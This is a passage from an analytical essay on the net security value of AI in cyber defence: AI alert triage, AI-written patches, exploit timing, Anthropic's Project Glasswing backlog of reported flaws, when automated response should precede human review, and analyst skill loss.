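The last column assumes the analysts finish the open alerts and then read closed ones at random. In that case the AI never lowers the number of attacks caught, because it only changes the order in which they read alerts. The harm to the well-staffed SOC comes from its decision to stop reading closed alerts. A manager who buys the AI to cut staff therefore takes a different risk from one who keeps the staff and redirects their time.

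In general, an AI that closes alerts helps when

share of attacks it leaves open × recognition with AI > share of attacks the team would have read × recognition without AI

In this example, the comparison is 0.6 × 0.9 with the AI against 0.4 × 0.9 without it. Overtrust can lower the share of attacks that analysts recognise when they use the AI. If they skim the 105 open alerts and recognise fewer than 60% of the attacks among them, they catch fewer than 3.6, and even the overloaded SOC does worse with the AI than without it. But the shorter queue could also help them recognise more attacks, since attacks make up nearly 6% of it instead of 1%, and people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

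The assumption that analysts read alerts at random favours the AI, because most SOCs sort alerts by severity in some way. If the 400 alerts that analysts read unaided included six of the 10 attacks, the analysts would catch 5.4 and the AI would add nothing.

Counting the attacks caught can also give the wrong answer, because some attacks do more harm than others. Suppose that eight of the 10 attacks would each cause 10 hours of work and the other two would each cause 1,000. Reading at random, the analysts catch 36% of each kind and avoid about 750 hours of work. If the four attacks that the AI closes include both serious ones, the analysts catch 5.4 of the minor attacks and avoid only 54 hours. The SOC then catches more attacks than it would by reading at random but suffers far more harm. This is plausible because the stealthy intruders that AI triage tends to miss are often the dangerous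 ones.

### An example with patches

Suppose that an engineer takes 30 days to produce a patch, and 95% of such patches are right. An AI produces one in a day. A wrong patch of either kind goes unnoticed for 180 days, after which the team fixes the flaw properly. The expected time for which the software stays vulnerable is

human patch: 30 + 0.05 × 180 = 39 days

AI patch: 1 + (chance it is wrong) × 180 days

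The AI patch matches the human one if it is correct about 79% of the time. In Team Atlanta's tests, about 80% of the best agents' passing patches were correct, which is close to that threshold. On PatchBench's harder flaws, 61% of the best agent's passing patches were correct, which would mean 71 days of exposure.

The required accuracy depends heavily on how long a wrong patch stays in place. The AI patch wins when

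chance it is wrong < 0.05 + 29 ÷ (days until someone notices)

If the team finds wrong patches within 30 days, AI patching reduces exposure at any accuracy. Even if every AI patch were wrong, the software would be exposed for at most 31 days, compared with 31.5 days for the human patch. If wrong patches go unnoticed for a year, AI patches must be correct about 87% of the time to reduce exposure.

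The team could install the AI patch on the first day, keep the ticket open and let the engineer finish the human patch on day 30. Assuming that the second patch does not undo a good first one, the exposure is one day when the AI is right and 39 days when it is wrong. Even if the AI is right only 61% of the time, the average is about 16 days, much better than waiting for the human patch. If people stop working on the flaw once the crash stops, the average rises to 71 days. Overtrust leads to this extra exposure because an engineer who believes that the AI has fixed the flaw will close the ticket.

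All these figures treat every day of exposure as equally dangerous, which is rarely true. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | How often the AI patch has to be right |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| The human patch takes seven days | 92% |
| Days before any patch are three times as dangerous as days after a wrong one | 47% |
| Days after a wrong patch are three times as dangerous as days before any patch | 90% |

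A day without a patch is more dangerous than a day with a faulty one when attackers already have an exploit and even the faulty patch blocks it. The reverse is true when no outsider knew of the vulnerability until the patch drew attention to it. Neither comparison includes the damage from a patch that breaks the program, which the team would have to add separately.

### How soon do attackers arrive?

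Arguments for faster defence usually start with Mandiant's estimate that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024.

The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If they exploit four flaws 37 days before the patch and six others 13 days after it, the mean is −7 days, yet fast patching could still protect people against the six. The mean is negative because of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the 100 in 2023.

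Fast patching has some value even against zero-days. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before Microsoft patched it, and three more did so after the patches shipped. An organisation that installed the patch on the first day could still have kept the later groups out.

Other measurements seem to contradict each other. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports data from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026, which suggest that attackers usually move at once. But Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws that CISA lists as exploited and found a median gap of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. The gap was zero or negative for 12.9% of the flaws and more than a year for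 46.9%.

Part of the difference probably comes from which flaws each source counts. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* covers newly disclosed flaws and gives a median of five days before CISA lists them as exploited. A count of new flaws leaves out those that attackers will only start exploiting years later. Heaton's count includes flaws with such long delays, but it may exaggerate the delay, because CISA started its list only in 2021 and added many flaws that attackers had been using for years.

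In the patch example, early exploitation is a reason to install a patch quickly, while late exploitation is a reason to worry about a wrong patch that goes unnoticed for 180 days. A team that closes the ticket in the first week may be well protected against the first attackers but exposed to those who arrive a year later.

Patching quickly also gains little for most flaws, because attackers exploit few of them. According to Rapid7, attackers exploited 0.8% of disclosed flaws in 2025. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) likewise finds that exploitation is concentrated in a small, high-impact subset. If each patch needs the 100 minutes of checking suggested earlier, reviewing patches for 1,000 flaws takes about 1,670 hours, while reviewing patches for the 100 flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit takes about 167. A team that can rank flaws even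 roughly by likelihood of exploitation can therefore patch the likeliest targets quickly and still check each patch carefully.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the rating agency Moody's. That is nearly three times the 30 days in the example. The longer delay may not strengthen the case for AI patches, though, if organisations spend most of it waiting to install a patch that already exists, because an AI that writes patches faster would not shorten that wait.

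### Project Glasswing's backlog

The largest public test of AI-assisted defence so far shows what happens when AI speeds up only one step. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives organisations responsible for important software access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they can find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts for the open-source part on a dashboard, which on 2 November showed:

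| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws and under 2% of the candidates. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, had already reported that the limit on progress used to be finding flaws and is now how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure is likely to understate the delay because most of the flaws were still unpatched.

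Critics put the number of fixes much lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, only 15 more than in September. Over the same period, the dashboard's total rose from 421 patches to 629; the September figure is from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger may lag because Anthropic withholds the details of a finding until its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck is right that the two records don't match, but the claim that fixes have stalled is probably wrong.

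The backlog is still growing. In those two months, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger, more than 20 for every newly patched flaw. At the recent pace, maintainers would need about three years to patch everything already reported, assuming all of it is real.

Many of the reported findings may not be reliable, since 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, puts the number of unverified reports at nearly 5,000, apparently confusing it with the total. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, Stenberg rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine.

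The dashboard's 94.2% confirmation rate does not contradict this. It covers only findings that the security firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. Claude's severity ratings are also inflated. According to Garrity, among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would see almost every flaw marked urgent and have little idea which to fix first.

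False reports do harm by taking time from the people who write fixes. A maintainer who has 20 hours a week, and needs one hour to check a report and four more to fix a real flaw, can fix four flaws a week if every report is real. If three in four reports are false, as among the curl reports that Stenberg had ruled on, each fix takes eight hours and the maintainer manages 2.5 a week. A maintainer who already had plenty of real reports therefore fixes fewer flaws, while one who used to hear of only one real flaw a week fixes more.

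Unlike an AI that closes alerts, which removes work and so helps overloaded teams, an AI that finds flaws adds work and so helps teams with time to spare. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a service that fits this pattern. It sends projects unreviewed findings as soon as a scan ends, and the company built it for projects that already keep up with verified reports. Maintainers who opt in choose to accept less accurate findings in order to get them sooner.

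Better AI patches would not necessarily clear maintainers' queues. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026), a maintainer, points out that someone has to decide whether each submitted fix is valid and breaks nothing else.

Results are much better where one organisation finds the flaw, owns the code and ships the fix. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos in a single release of its Firefox browser. Business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, a speed Anthropic attributes largely to their repairing their own code. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, the public dashboard omits repairs that partners make to their own products, so the backlog is a poor guide to the value of the whole project. Outsiders also have difficulty checking these unlisted repairs. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s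 Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking people to trust it.

### When attackers use the same AI

The flaws an AI finds existed before it looked, so a backlog of unfixed flaws makes people less safe only if it takes time from more urgent work or if attackers find the flaws in the meantime.

Others do seem to find the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to about 1,650 in November, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice. But if well-meaning researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools could too.

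Public information about a flaw shortens attackers' search. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit. If so, keeping quiet about a flaw while a project prepares its release gives less protection than it used to. A patch in a public project is one such clue, because it shows which lines the developers thought were dangerous. A wrong patch reveals this without fixing the flaw, which is why the required accuracy in the patch example could rise to 90%.

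LWN's *Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's optimistic argument that attackers have long benefited from flaws that only months of expert work could reveal, and that making flaws easy to find removes this advantage. A defender who can find every flaw could eventually fix all the serious ones, and an attacker needs at least one. The argument is sound for a browser maker that repairs flaws quickly and updates its users automatically. It is much weaker for a hospital device that nobody has updated since 2019, because making its flaws easier to find helps only the attacker.

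Anthropic has tried to keep the advantage with defenders by restricting its strongest models. In August it began letting business customers receive results from Claude Mythos 5 scans without direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Anthropic expects other companies to build comparable models soon, which would end this head start. Its value therefore depends on how many flaws people repair before then.

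Evidence of large-scale harm from AI-equipped attackers is still limited. Mandiant did not consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI and blamed the vast majority on human and systemic failures, although the models have improved greatly since. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and presented this as a sign that the danger was overstated. That conclusion is premature, because at Rapid7's exploitation rate of 0.8% for disclosed flaws, one would expect only three or four. The number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws first.

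### Act first or check first?

Some attacks leave an analyst little time to read an alert and decide how to respond. Criminals who break into a computer often hand their access to a second group, which steals data or demands a ransom. Mandiant reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The short hand-off time is less alarming than it sounds, because hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The time is so short because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Help Net Security describes one case in which about 70 minutes passed before the second group began to work by hand. An analyst could stop that intruder if the alert reached them within the hour, but not if it waited in a queue until the next morning. An AI that only moved such alerts to the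 front of the queue might do nearly as much good as one that acted by itself.

Mandiant advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because a minor infection may be the first stage of a serious attack. An AI triage tool that has learned from analysts to close minor alerts will close the ones that now need a quick response.

Whether an AI tool should act without waiting for human review depends largely on what happens if it is wrong. By the rule given earlier for automated response, disconnecting a critical server was worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was above 91%, because a mistaken disconnection would lose 1,000 hours of work and delay during a real attack would lose 100. Suppose the 1,000 hours build up evenly over a day offline. If an analyst checks every automatic disconnection within an hour and reverses the mistaken ones, a mistake loses about 42 hours, and the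 threshold drops to about 30%. Quick review afterwards can therefore make fast action safe when review beforehand would take too long.

This works only if the action can be undone, and most actions are reversible only in part:

| Action | How the team reverses it | What it cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| Lock an account | Unlock it | The time its owner lost |
| Disconnect a server | Reconnect it | Orders or appointments missed meanwhile |
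| Close an alert | Reopen it | The intruder's head start, and any logs deleted since |
| Publish a patch | Replace it | The clue it gave attackers |
| Delete a suspicious file | Restore a backup, if one exists | Evidence of how the file arrived |

Closing an alert is often not the most harmless action in the table, although it looks like it. Reopening the alert achieves little once the logs are gone, and many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Mandiant describes intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM and stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. A SOC that lets AI close alerts should keep the underlying logs for longer than it is likely to take to discover a wrong verdict.

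The case for acting before human review is strongest when an attack is under way or likely within days, the action is easy to reverse, and the review would otherwise wait in a queue that nobody will reach. An overloaded security operations centre should probably let even a mediocre AI lock an ordinary user's account at night. Anthropic's advice that network defenders test and install patches more quickly fits the same circumstances.

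Caution makes more sense when people would otherwise do the work well, when a mistake would stay hidden for months, or when one change reaches thousands of machines at once. Getting a patch six days sooner adds little security if no outsider knows about the flaw and the program's maintainers could fix it properly within a week. A team can also limit the risk while an engineer studies the patch by switching off the vulnerable feature or blocking outside access to it, and both steps are easy to undo.

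### The slow cost of lost skill

The examples so far cover a single day or a single patch. Over several years, an AI could also change how well people work without it. In the alert example, suppose analysts who now see only 105 alerts a day lose a tenth of their ability to recognise attacks each year. After four years, their recognition has fallen from 90% to 59%, and they catch about 3.5 attacks a day with the AI, slightly fewer than the 3.6 they caught before they had it.

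The loss is worse on a day when the AI is unavailable or an attacker has learned to fool it. Analysts with the same hours and 59% recognition would catch 2.4 attacks unaided. If the SOC had also cut its staff to the number needed for 105 alerts, they would catch about 0.6. An AI that raises net security on nearly every day could therefore leave the organisation badly exposed when it fails or is fooled.

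The 10% rate is invented. None of the studies of security staff described earlier followed the same people for long enough to measure skill loss, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A team can guard against skill loss with little extra work by having analysts investigate some alerts each week without the AI. This keeps them in practice and shows whether they are getting worse at recognising attacks.

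### What organisations should record

To measure net security, a security operations centre (SOC) should trace each confirmed intrusion back to its first alert and record whether the AI closed that alert, an analyst dismissed it, or nobody read it. Counts of closed alerts or merged patches do not measure net security. The SOC should include intrusions that outsiders reported, since its own tools missed them. It should also record the time from first alert to containment and estimate the damage, because a simple count gives a serious attack the same weight as a trivial one.

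For each patch, the team should record when the report arrived, when the patch was ready and when the last affected machine had it. It should also record every patch that it later had to repair, how long the fault went unnoticed, and any service that the patch broke. The team could then replace the invented 30 days, 95% and 180 days in the patch example with its own figures. The 180 days matters most because it determines how accurate an AI patch has to be, and few teams know their own figure.

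Both kinds of record should include the minutes people spent on review. A tool that saves an hour of investigation but adds 50 minutes of checking saves only ten minutes, much less than a buyer would expect from the vendor's figures.

None of this shows what would have happened without the AI. To find out, a SOC can stage the same kinds of attack with and without the AI, choosing at random which weeks to use it. The SOC would need about 116 staged attacks under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the alert example, where analysts caught 36% of attacks alone and 54% with the AI. That is a lot for one organisation, but several could pool their results. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) already recommends realistic test attacks that measure how long a team takes to detect and respond, so many SOCs would only have to add the weeks without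 AI.
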